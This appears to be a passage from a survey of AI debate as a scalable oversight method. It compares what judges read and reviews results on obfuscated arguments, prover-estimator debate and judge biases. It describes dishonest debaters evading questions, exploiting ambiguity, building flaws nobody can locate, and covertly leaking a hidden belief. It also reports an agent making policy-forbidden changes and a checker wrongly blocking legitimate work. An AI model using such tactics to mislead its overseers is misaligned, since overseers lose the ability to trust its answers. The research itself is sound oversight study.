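Bowman conceded that these debates might become very long and costly, and proposed them as a last resort for important questions, with a small group of heavily trained judges. He also said that the method fails, however patient the judges are, if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human to judge.

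The experiments in the progress update tested much less than the agenda proposed. Earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote one long argument without seeing the other's. The judge read both in full, but with only one round, it could not compare rounds and the debaters did not have to worry about another. The results still bear on whether a judge can learn to use the arguments it reads. After 50 training steps, a judge based on Claude 2 was right on 77.7% of new questions, up from 73.1%. A judge trained on the same questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%.

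### What a full transcript leaves out

Even a full transcript omits much of what the debaters read and worked out. The largest omission is probably their private reasoning. A debater may write pages of reasoning before a 100-word statement, and those pages may show that it knows its claim is false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) treats this kind of gap as normal. In its formal model, each participant sees only the messages it sent or received, so the judge sees nothing of a debater's own enquiries.

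A designer could also show the judge the debaters' reasoning, but the reasoning would then affect the verdict. Training would reward debaters for reasoning that impresses the judge, and they might start writing it to persuade, as they do their speeches. An auditor whose findings never affect the reward could read the reasoning with less risk of this, but would not punish lies during training.

A transcript can also leave out most of the source material. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the two sides together could quote at most 500 characters a round from stories that averaged about 27,700 characters. At that rate, they would need at least 56 rounds to quote all of a story of average length. Bowman sees this possibility as a flaw in the test, because the judge could then read the story and ignore the arguments.

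Designers also withhold some information from the judge on purpose. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so Michael and colleagues released both statements in a round together to stop judges from using the delay as a clue. Other designers give the judge more than the transcript. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores student essays by having one model argue for an essay's strengths and another for its weaknesses. The judge also receives a rough measure of each model's confidence, taken from the probability of the first word or word fragment in its message.

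### What the judge reads and what the judge uses

The view on paper is the text the designer gives the judge, and the view in effect is the part of that text that could change the verdict if it were different. A judge may receive A1 but reach the same verdict whatever A1 contains. The diagram then shows an arrow from A1 to J even though A1 doesn't affect the verdict. An experimenter can look for such arrows by altering one statement in a finished debate and asking the judge for a new verdict.

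In the earlier example, if the judge has the whole transcript but notices fewer than 40% of contradictions, Bob has as good a reason to deny his concession as he would if the judge had never seen it.

Michael and colleagues found that human judges had missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the debates that ended with a wrong verdict. That percentage is rough because it represents only about nine debates. Making people read every turn doesn't solve the problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories and had to spend a minimum time on each of six turns and mark it as read. In most debates, one side used padding, jargon, fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. These tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether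 or not that side was right. The study included only debates in which the tactic had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

Model judges have trouble with long debates too, although much of the direct evidence concerns old models. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o and three other models to rank the arguments in each act of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, then compared their rankings with those from a formula that scores each argument by the strength of the arguments supporting and attacking it. With the most helpful prompts, the average correlation was 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments, 0.28 for one with 33 and 0.33 for one with 39. The three acts also differ in content, so length may not explain the lower correlations, and agreeing with a formula isn't the same as finding the truth. *DebateBench*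 (2025) found GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Haiku 3.5 unreliable on full transcripts of competitive debates. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy in judging debates about Covid and climate claims also varied with who spoke first.

Newer studies, which don't use debates, have mixed results. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) divided the texts in each of six datasets into four groups by length. Accuracy generally fell with length in three of the datasets, which isn't enough to conclude that longer texts are worse in general. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents. The best overall scores were 45.7% for assessing reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for the final report. Several leading models could spot errors in the structure of a tool call but had much more trouble spotting claims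 that didn't match the evidence, which a debate judge needs to catch.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares cut and uncut text more directly, though it uses agent logs rather than debates. The agents served simulated airline and shop customers in a benchmark called tau2-bench, and could change records in a database. A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each log and passed or failed it. In the main experiment, Im shortened long tool results and removed the middle of any transcript over 12,000 characters.

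Two people labelled 120 of these episodes, 57 of which had exceeded the limit, and the judge then read all 120 again without cuts. Its agreement with the human labels changed by at most 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could be due to chance. In 11 episodes, the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade. The judge passed all 11 when it read the shortened logs and 10 when it read the full ones. A version of the judge that also received the policy passed all 11 both times.

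GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge, used the text better. It passed 6 of the 11 when it read uncut logs without the policy. With the policy, it passed none of them, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered entirely correct.

Im also found a case in which cutting the text did harm. A checker model had to approve each change before the agent made it, but it read a digest with only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, the status of an order appeared at character 950. The checker rejected a legitimate request five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the status, and the system then blocked the change. The cut text misled this checker, which was looking for the relevant fact, even though the full text had barely helped a judge that failed to act on such a fact.

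In a debate, the opponent can tell the judge which fact to look for. None of the agent logs had an opponent, so the small effect of uncut text there may understate its value in a debate. But a judge may repeat a critic's conclusion instead of checking it. Im also compared judgments of finished logs, so the result doesn't show how agents would behave if they were trained under each view.

### What an honest debater can still disclose

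A full transcript may convey information that nobody asked for. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is using only true evidence, chosen to also suggest that the owner neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also picks up a belief about the owner that the debater wanted to plant.

Their model gives the debater a task objective, Φ, such as winning, and a latent objective, Ψ, such as spreading the second belief. The debater maximizes the expected value of

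Φ + λΨ

where λ is the weight on the latent objective. It considers only strategies that keep its expected performance on the task at or above some threshold, γ. When several strategies would win about as often, the latent objective decides between them.

Holland and colleagues prove their main results for a formal debate about a long random computation. Alice claims that the computation outputs 1 at least two-thirds of the time. In each of *T* rounds, she reports the probability that the next bit in the computation's record is 1, and the protocol draws the bit with that probability. Bob makes his own estimate and can stop the debate if hers looks wrong. The judge then tests her number by sampling. If Bob never stops the debate, the final bit decides the winner.

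Alice also knows a secret, *Q*, which is either +1 or −1. She adds Δ*Q* to her honest estimate each time, which pushes every report slightly up or down. Holland and colleagues measure disclosure as the mutual information between *Q* and what the judge sees, given the question. This is the number of bits the judge's view reveals about the secret.

They find that small pushes cost Alice almost nothing. If Δ is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the computation's true chance of outputting 1. Here *d* is about 150 times *K*, a measure of how sensitive the computation is to small errors. Meanwhile, disclosure grows at least in proportion to

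h × min(1, Δ²T)

where *h* is the initial uncertainty about the secret. The mechanism resembles a slightly biased coin. One toss reveals almost nothing about the bias, but after roughly 1/Δ² tosses an observer can tell which way it leans.

These numbers are far from those in any debate in ordinary language. When *K* is 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, and the disclosure term doesn't reach its maximum until *T* is about 5.8 million. But a debater writing in English chooses among far more than two messages at each turn. The theorems show that accurate reports and correct verdicts don't rule out disclosure, and Holland and colleagues ran no experiments to estimate how much occurs in practice.

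Shorter debates or restricted access to the transcript might reduce disclosure, but Holland and colleagues say that each would need a separate analysis of its effect on correctness. They instead analyse a remedy in which the judge looks at more of the earlier rounds. Bob may also object that Alice's errors over the last *W* rounds lean in one direction, and the judge then tests their average. An accurate Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who pushes by 1/(d√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time. Once *W* exceeds 256, this test catches some pushes that were previously too small to change the outcome. The test requires more work from the judge, who must be able to examine many earlier rounds together.

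## The case for showing one line of argument, a window or only the closing statements

Reading every round takes the judge time, and a hard question may have more relevant arguments than anyone could read. Irving and colleagues designed debate so that nobody has to read them all. The judge reads one line of argument, and competition between the debaters is supposed to make that line good evidence about the rest. If this works, a judge might be able to decide from even less, such as a few consecutive statements at a time or only the closing statements.

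### One path through a tree of arguments

The possible arguments about a question form a tree. In the holiday debate, the first branches are the destinations. Each destination has objections, and each objection has replies. Alice and Bob follow one path, from Bali to the passport to the expedited service, and never discuss Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers.

The right destination depends on the whole tree of possible arguments, but each debater tries to win by picking the strongest statement available at every turn. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have raised it. If Bob runs out of replies, the ones he didn't try would presumably have failed too. A line of argument chosen by strong opponents is therefore evidence about the branches the judge never sees. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play one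 game of Go and makes a fair guess at who is better, without being able to assess the moves.

This reasoning depends on some unusual rules. A debater who switches to a new line of argument loses, so if Alice answers Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she concedes that Bali beats Alaska. A debater also wins by exposing a single flaw, even if the opponent made several other points. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this unintuitive, because a judge may still believe an emotionally convincing point after another of the debater's points proves misleading.

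The opponents must also be strong. If Bob overlooks a good reply, the judge learns about Bob's skill rather than about Bali.

### Counting primes by checking one number

In one example from Irving and colleagues, a judge settles a huge calculation by checking a single number. The question is how many primes there are up to some limit. Alice states a total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until the range contains one number.

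Suppose the limit is 16. There are six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

At each step, the judge checks that Alice's two counts add up to the one she is defending. At the end, the judge checks whether 15 is prime. It isn't, so Bob wins. Because her total was false, Alice had to include an extra prime somewhere, though it didn't have to be 15. Doubling the limit adds only one round, so a limit of about a million takes 20 rounds, and the judge still checks only one number at the end.

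Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, gives an idea of how much debate adds to a judge's abilities. Suppose the judge is a fast algorithm, H, that answers yes or no. Without help, it can deal only with questions that are quick to answer. If one system proposes a solution, the judge can also deal with questions whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. In a debate of two statements about a question *q*, Alice wins if she can find a statement *x* that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies:

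there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. Counting primes is one of them, because a program can go through the numbers one by one and store only its place and a running total. The debate is just as compact, because at any point the debaters are disputing only the number of primes in one range.

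Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve all of it. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and Bob may need a lot of it, because he has to know the true counts himself to tell which half of Alice's count is false.

### A judge who follows three statements at a time

A debate can be too long to follow even when each step is simple. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements and a judge who can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, debate with this judge can still solve any problem in PSPACE, as long as the statements aren't too long. An amateur can judge a game of Go in the same way, by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score.

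The primes debate also suits such a judge. When Alice splits the range from 13 to 16, the judge needs the count she is defending for that range, which is two, and her counts for the two parts, which are one each. The judge no longer needs her original total of seven.

A windowed judge still reads every statement, but only a few at a time. A debate of 100 statements contains 98 windows of three. If the judge had a 1% chance of a mistake in each window, and the mistakes were independent, the judge would make at least one mistake in 63% of debates. The debaters could help by pointing to the window where the other side broke a rule, so that the judge could check it carefully. Irving and colleagues also say that windowed judging feels less natural, and that people restricted to windows may be weaker judges.

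*Debatrix* (2024) describes an AI judge for competitive debates that works somewhat like this. The model reads each new speech with its own analyses of the earlier ones, and gives its verdict after the last speech. Because it no longer sees the earlier speeches themselves, an early misreading can persist in its analyses.

### When the ending is enough

A judge can safely forget earlier rounds only if they contain nothing the judge still needs, so earlier claims have to be binding. Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof thousands of pages long in which Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. If Bob shows that the lemma is sound, Alice loses, because she has already named the first mistake and can't switch to another. Fixing the claim in advance also made lying much harder in their MNIST experiment.

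The judge must also be able to check each step using only what they can see at that point. Some versions of Go forbid a player from recreating any earlier position, and a judge who remembers only three moves can't enforce that rule. Chance events cause a deeper problem. If Alice reports 100 coin tosses one at a time and says "heads" every time, no single report looks wrong, though the whole sequence is almost impossible. Irving and colleagues raise this problem for debates about simulations with random steps but don't solve it.

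The last position must also contain everything the judge needs to decide the dispute, which is difficult when a judgment combines several lines of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarize the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the evidence can simply be added up, as the prime counts can, but they aren't sure that it works in general.

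Closing-only judging depends on these conditions even more than windowed judging does. Unlike the amateur at the Go board, who has checked the moves as well as the score, a judge who sees only the closing statements hasn't checked any earlier step, so something else must have held the debaters to the rules.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a software change where the closing statements might be enough for the judge. One debater wrote the code, and the other says one of its functions returns a wrong value. The dispute moves to a line that calls a software library, then to the library's documentation, and finally to which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the code. If both closing statements agree that the version settles the matter, the judge only needs to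 read them and check the version.

But the critic might write in its closing statement that the version was a side issue and that the real bug is elsewhere. As in the evasion example, the judge couldn't tell which side was describing the hidden rounds accurately.

A search of research preprints found no experiment in which judges read only the closing statements. The nearest test, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, instead keeps the opening statements and removes what follows.

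### What went wrong in free-text debates

Trials with people suggest that ordinary debates don't narrow to a checkable fact on their own. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report on work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which one debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics problem and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

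In the early trials, the debaters took turns writing free-form messages of up to 350 characters. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest one asked what "varying" meant and added its own question. Dishonest debaters also steered the debate, often by breaking the problem down misleadingly and then making individually true claims. Judges struggled to remember which questions the debaters had answered. The debates remained unreliable even when very capable judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task.

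These judges weren't limited to the closing statements, so their failures also weaken the case for the full transcript. However much the judge reads, an honest debater needs some way to keep the discussion on the flawed step.

Barnes and colleagues therefore wrote rules that force a debate to narrow. In each round, each side supports its position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater either concedes an objection or challenges it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The verdict on the last round decides the whole debate. The judge still receives all the earlier rounds, because the claims in the last round may be unclear without them.

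Their own example shows why the earlier rounds can matter. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater says there are nine. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, and then to the claim that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". The claim is true if "between" includes 5, since 5 and 7 are both prime, and false if it doesn't. A judge who saw only this round would have one simple fact to check, but couldn't tell which meaning the debater's earlier arithmetic relied on.

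### Questioning a copy from earlier in the debate

Taking a claim out of its context tends to make it more ambiguous. A debater can use a claim X in one sense to argue that X is true and in another to argue that X implies Y. In one physics debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water after it sinks, but the ice and air together do not. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and a tight character limit left the honest side little room to explain the trick.

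Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. In a debate between AI systems, the operator saves a copy of each debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of the later debate and so can't adapt its answer to it. The opponent may ask the question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. In the primes example, the answer is that "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and up to 10, which makes the claim false. If the debater had included 5, the honest side would have attacked how the two counts were combined.

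Cross-examination holds debaters to their earlier claims without adding much to what the judge reads, because the judge sees only one question and one answer from the questioning. In theory, it extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, because debaters can argue about calculations whose intermediate states are too large to write in the transcript. Human debaters have no saved copies to question, so Barnes and colleagues proposed questioning a teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed statement. They suspect that debaters could still defeat the method with some mixture of evasion and inconsistency.

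### False arguments that nobody can pin down

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows roughly where the flaw in the opponent's argument is. But Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can locate.

Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says that it has no prime factors picks some number X and claims that there are none below X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. If the honest debater could reliably tell which, repeating the process would factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. Bob avoids this difficulty in the prime-counting debate only because he has unlimited computing power.

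Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They also give a more general recipe for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a claim A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and argues for "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can split both again in a similar way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 small claims and only one is false, so a judge who follows a single path will almost always arrive at a true claim.

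The path argument relied on a strong opponent steering the debate to the false step. An opponent who can't find that step can do little better than choose at random.

A judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says that it is sound, the other says that it contains an error somewhere, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be correct. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, dishonest debaters could build such arguments for every physics question the two had been studying. They concluded that debate can support an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it would take many errors to overturn it.

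Barnes and Christiano also found that win-or-lose verdicts reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. If the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest debater will look more accurate 98% of the time. They therefore score the stated probabilities instead of counting wins. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 relative to the honest one if the claim is true and loses about 5.3 if it is false.

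### Writing out the argument and checking one step

One response is to make a debater write out the whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) have one debater, Alice, write out every step of a calculation. The other, Bob, names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only that step and the earlier parts it directly depends on, and decides the debate by whether the step is correct. In the simplest version, a million-step calculation needs no more human judgments than a hundred-step one. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the work of solving the problem.

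The judge reads very little, but Alice has reason to get every step right because Bob can show the judge any of them. The record is fixed, so she can't reinterpret it after he objects.

The method also allows for disagreement among human judges. Suppose Alice, reviewing research on caffeine and learning, says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a certain study clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at it, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them call it flawed.

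These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The argument must be short enough to write out in full, in steps that a patient person could check, and the debaters must be able to predict human judgments accurately. The conclusion also can't depend on tiny differences in those judgments. It can depend on the average of many people's answers, for example, but not on whether the number of people who said yes is odd or even, because changing one answer would reverse the result.

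The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues calls writing everything out a significant sacrifice. In the software example, the coder would have to explain why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' slides on their 2024 work still list obfuscated arguments as a problem for the future.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

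In prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks a sub-claim where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and then splits that sub-claim. A human judges only the final claim. In earlier rounds, an automatic check compares Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply. Alice gains if she correctly predicts the direction of his error, and more if the error is large.

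Suppose an argument has 1,024 sub-claims and one is false, but nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only about 0.1 percentage points. Alice gains almost nothing, and Bob wins if neither debater can find a flaw.

The same rule can defeat an honest argument. Suppose a correct proof has 1,000 steps and Bob gives each an independent 99.9% chance of being right. His estimate for each step is nearly right, but together the estimates give the whole proof only a 37% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each sub-claim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε.

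For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. Errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would be enough to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4.

Stability affects whether the method is useful, but not whether it is safe. Without it, an honest Bob can still win on average against false arguments, but some true arguments will also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim she uses. Their result holds on average over many questions, so an individual verdict may be wrong. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is about a billion when *q* is 10, so Alice can't split a claim into many parts at once. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the earlier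 definition of stability, and experiments with language models remain future work.

### Penalizing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with a simpler protocol whose guarantee applies to each question individually. After Alice splits a claim into sub-claims, Bob can either pick one to debate next or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

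Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If her claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If she had said that only 50 papers support it, a single error could overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He would instead object that the argument is too fragile.

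If the debate goes through three splits of this kind, Bob's chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, so one path is weak evidence about the whole tree. A 95% chance of catching the lie at least once would require about 190 debates, still far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of the tree. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers, and assumes nothing about how those answers relate to each other.

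The human judge reads little in these protocols, but the result depends on the judge getting it right. In May 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote that a safety argument based on prover-estimator debate would require human answers to the final questions to be reliable enough to reward correct answers. Developers would also need evidence that the debaters weren't deliberately avoiding winning strategies, and the institute didn't yet know how to get it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn in their slides that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong. A debater who can choose the path might learn to lead every dispute to such a question.

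## The case for limiting how much the debaters may say

A designer can also save the judge's time by limiting how much the debaters may say. The judge then reads the whole transcript, so a debater can still lose because of anything it says. But the debaters have to leave things out, and each will leave out whatever hurts its own case. How well such a debate works depends on how many arguments the question needs and how the judge interprets the omissions.

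### Five aspects and two arguments

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) works out the best rules for a listener who has time for only two arguments in total. The listener must decide between two debaters, Alice and Bob. Five aspects of the case each favour one of them, and whoever has at least three deserves to win. Both debaters know which side each aspect favours, but the listener doesn't. To make an argument, a debater shows that one aspect is in its favour. Debaters can't fake this, and they can't present evidence for the other side.

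Each of the five aspects can favor either debater, so there are 32 possible cases. For each format, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that gives the wrong verdict in the fewest cases.

| Who speaks | Rule | Wrong verdicts in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, twice | She wins by showing any two aspects | 10 |
| Alice, twice | She wins by showing two of aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
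| Both at once | Bob wins if his aspect is next to hers on a circle of five | 5 |
| Alice, then Bob | Bob wins only with certain replies to each aspect | 3 |

The first rule gives the wrong verdict whenever exactly two aspects favour Alice. The second requires the two aspects she shows to be in the same group. If three aspects favour her, at least two of them must be in the same group, so she never loses a case she should win. She wins a case she should lose only when exactly two aspects favour her and both are in the same group. When both debaters speak at once, there are ten cases in which neither has an argument that is sure to win. The listener judges these correctly half the time, so they count as five wrong verdicts.

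The best format lets Bob reply. To win, he must answer aspect 1 with aspect 2, aspect 2 with 3 or 5, aspect 3 with 4, aspect 4 with 2 or 5, and aspect 5 with 1 or 4, even though all five aspects carry the same weight. If Alice shows aspect 1 and Bob answers with aspect 3, the listener takes this to mean that Bob couldn't show aspect 2, and so learns about three aspects from two arguments.

People seem to read replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent had shown that education had worsened in Bangkok, and the students could reply with equally good evidence from one of four other cities. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, the closest of the four to Bangkok. In another version, the opponent cited an expert's report on Tuesday's television programmes, and 69%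 of 58 students preferred to reply with Wednesday's report over Thursday's.

The listener needs both arguments to apply the rule. If the listener saw only Bob's reply, as in closing-only judging, even the best rule would give the wrong verdict in ten cases, more than three times as many as with both arguments. One such rule lets Bob win whenever he can show aspect 1. Hiding half the debate adds this many errors because a debate this short contains very little that the listener can do without.

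The debaters must also know the rule, and the listener must follow it. Glazer and Rubinstein show that a listener who is free to choose has no reason to abandon the best rule once everyone expects it. But they also describe a more natural equilibrium, which gives seven wrong verdicts. In it, Alice raises the first aspect that favours her, and Bob replies with the next aspect after hers that favours him. If there isn't one, he uses the first aspect that favours him. An easily stated rule, such as "answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city", also gives seven wrong verdicts.

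The errors would disappear if the debaters could make bolder claims. Suppose Alice names three aspects that she says favour her, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them doesn't. The listener then checks at most one fact and is always right. So the errors come from limiting the debaters to bare facts as well as from limiting the length. In the prime-counting debate, too, Alice's counts cover far more numbers than the judge checks.

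### How many arguments are enough

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, allow more than two arguments. In what they call a feature debate, the world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, and the question asks for the value of some function *f* of those features. Each debater gives an answer. They then take turns revealing the true value of one feature at a time, up to *N* features each. The judge begins with correct probabilities for every possible world, updates them after each argument and ends with an estimate, E. If the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first one receives

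|E − a₂| − |E − a₁|

and the second receives the same amount with the opposite sign. Each debater therefore wants its answer to be closer than the other's to wherever the judge ends up.

If the correct answer depends on at most *N* features, two debaters who play optimally will both give that answer. Either debater could reveal every relevant feature alone, so neither can gain by giving a different one. This is no longer guaranteed when the answer depends on *N* + 1 features. For some questions, the worst-case error is then 1, the maximum, and for others the average error is one half.

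### The parity of three bits

The change can be abrupt, as with the parity of three random bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. If the bits are 1, 0 and 0, the correct answer is "odd". A judge who has seen only two of the bits is still at 50%, because the third could make the total odd or even.

Alice answers "odd" and Bob answers "even". With two arguments each, Alice reveals the first two bits, and Bob stalls by revealing two irrelevant facts. The judge has heard four true facts and still gives each answer a 50% chance. With three arguments each, Alice can reveal all three bits, and Bob cannot stop her.

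The shorter debate also penalizes the right answer. A debater answers 1 for "odd", 0 for "even" or 0.5 for "could be either". With two arguments each, E stays at 0.5, so if Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 0.5, she receives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Training would therefore teach both debaters to answer 0.5, although both know all three bits. With three arguments each, E reaches 1, and Alice receives 0.5 for the same two answers.

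This failure depends on how the judge reasons. The judge in a feature debate treats the facts as if nobody had selected them. A more suspicious judge might notice that Bob knew the third bit and changed the subject. Suppose this judge rules by parity if the debaters reveal all three bits, and otherwise rules for whoever revealed more. With two arguments each, an honest debater whose rival claims the wrong parity can always either ensure that all three bits are revealed or reveal two more than the rival, so the judge always rules correctly. With one argument each, the debaters can reveal the same number of bits, and the rule fails.

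Like Glazer and Rubinstein's listener, a judge who draws conclusions from silence may therefore manage with a shorter debate. But the judge must recognize the relevant facts, which is easy with three bits and can be hard in a dispute about medicine or code.

### When the same limit favours one side

Parity is equally hard for both debaters to prove, but other questions are harder for one side. Suppose ten machine parts each have an even chance of having passed an inspection, and the question is whether all ten passed. Alice correctly argues that they did, and Bob argues that they didn't. After Alice has revealed five passes, the judge still gives her answer only a 1 in 32 chance, and after nine it gives her an even chance. Bob only has to avoid mentioning the parts. A limit of nine arguments each therefore favors Bob, because Alice needs ten arguments to prove her answer and he doesn't need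 to make any.

A dishonest debater can also raise objections that take longer to answer than to make. Kovařík and Carey construct questions that contain an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. As long as nobody mentions either, the judge's estimate is unaffected. Once Bob reveals the problem, the estimate falls to zero, and Alice has to spend a turn revealing the fix. If each fix takes three facts, and each fact takes a turn, two objections can use up six of her turns. Penalties for lying wouldn't stop Bob, because everything he said is true.

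In some debates, whoever speaks last wins. One example is the parity question with a long row of bits, very few of which are ones. After each revealed 1, the judge is confident that no more will come, so the next 1 moves the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. To check for problems like this, Kovařík and Carey suggest holding the same debate with the speaking order reversed and comparing the results. If reversing the order can change the judge's final estimate by δ when the debaters are optimal, at least one answer that they could rationally give is off by δ/2 or more. A small difference doesn't prove that the answer is right, because both orders could lead to the same mistake.

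Short debates do much better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. The judge's belief can then be written as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the probability that Alice is right. Each argument adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others, so the debaters have reason to use their strongest ones. If they also use them first, the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose the log-odds are 3 in Alice's favour, a probability of about 95%. Bob's latest argument lowered them by 0.4, and he has five left. Since none of those can be stronger, together they can lower the log-odds by at most 2. Alice would still be ahead, so the judge can stop without changing the verdict.

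### A judge who takes in one digit at a time

A limit on the number of arguments doesn't help much if a single argument can contain more than the judge can absorb. Kovařík and Carey therefore also study debates in which each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature. Debaters must reveal each feature's digits in order. If a feature is 0.75, which is 0.11 in binary, the judge learns from the first digit that it is at least 0.5, and from the second that it is at least 0.75.

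The judge can then reach a nearly correct answer long before knowing any feature exactly, provided that small changes in the features make only small changes in the answer. Kovařík and Carey assume that the possible influence of each feature is half that of the one before it. With *N* arguments per debater, the error is then at most

L / 2^⌊√N⌋

where *L* measures how sensitive the answer is to the features, and the brackets round √N down to a whole number. If *L* is 1, the bound is 1/4 with four arguments each, 1/16 with sixteen and about 1/1,000 with a hundred.

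Halving the length of the debate loses some precision on a question like this, but on a parity question it may make the debate useless to the judge. It is hard to choose a limit because a designer who knew how many facts a question depends on would already know a good deal about the answer.

### Four chosen pixels and six random ones

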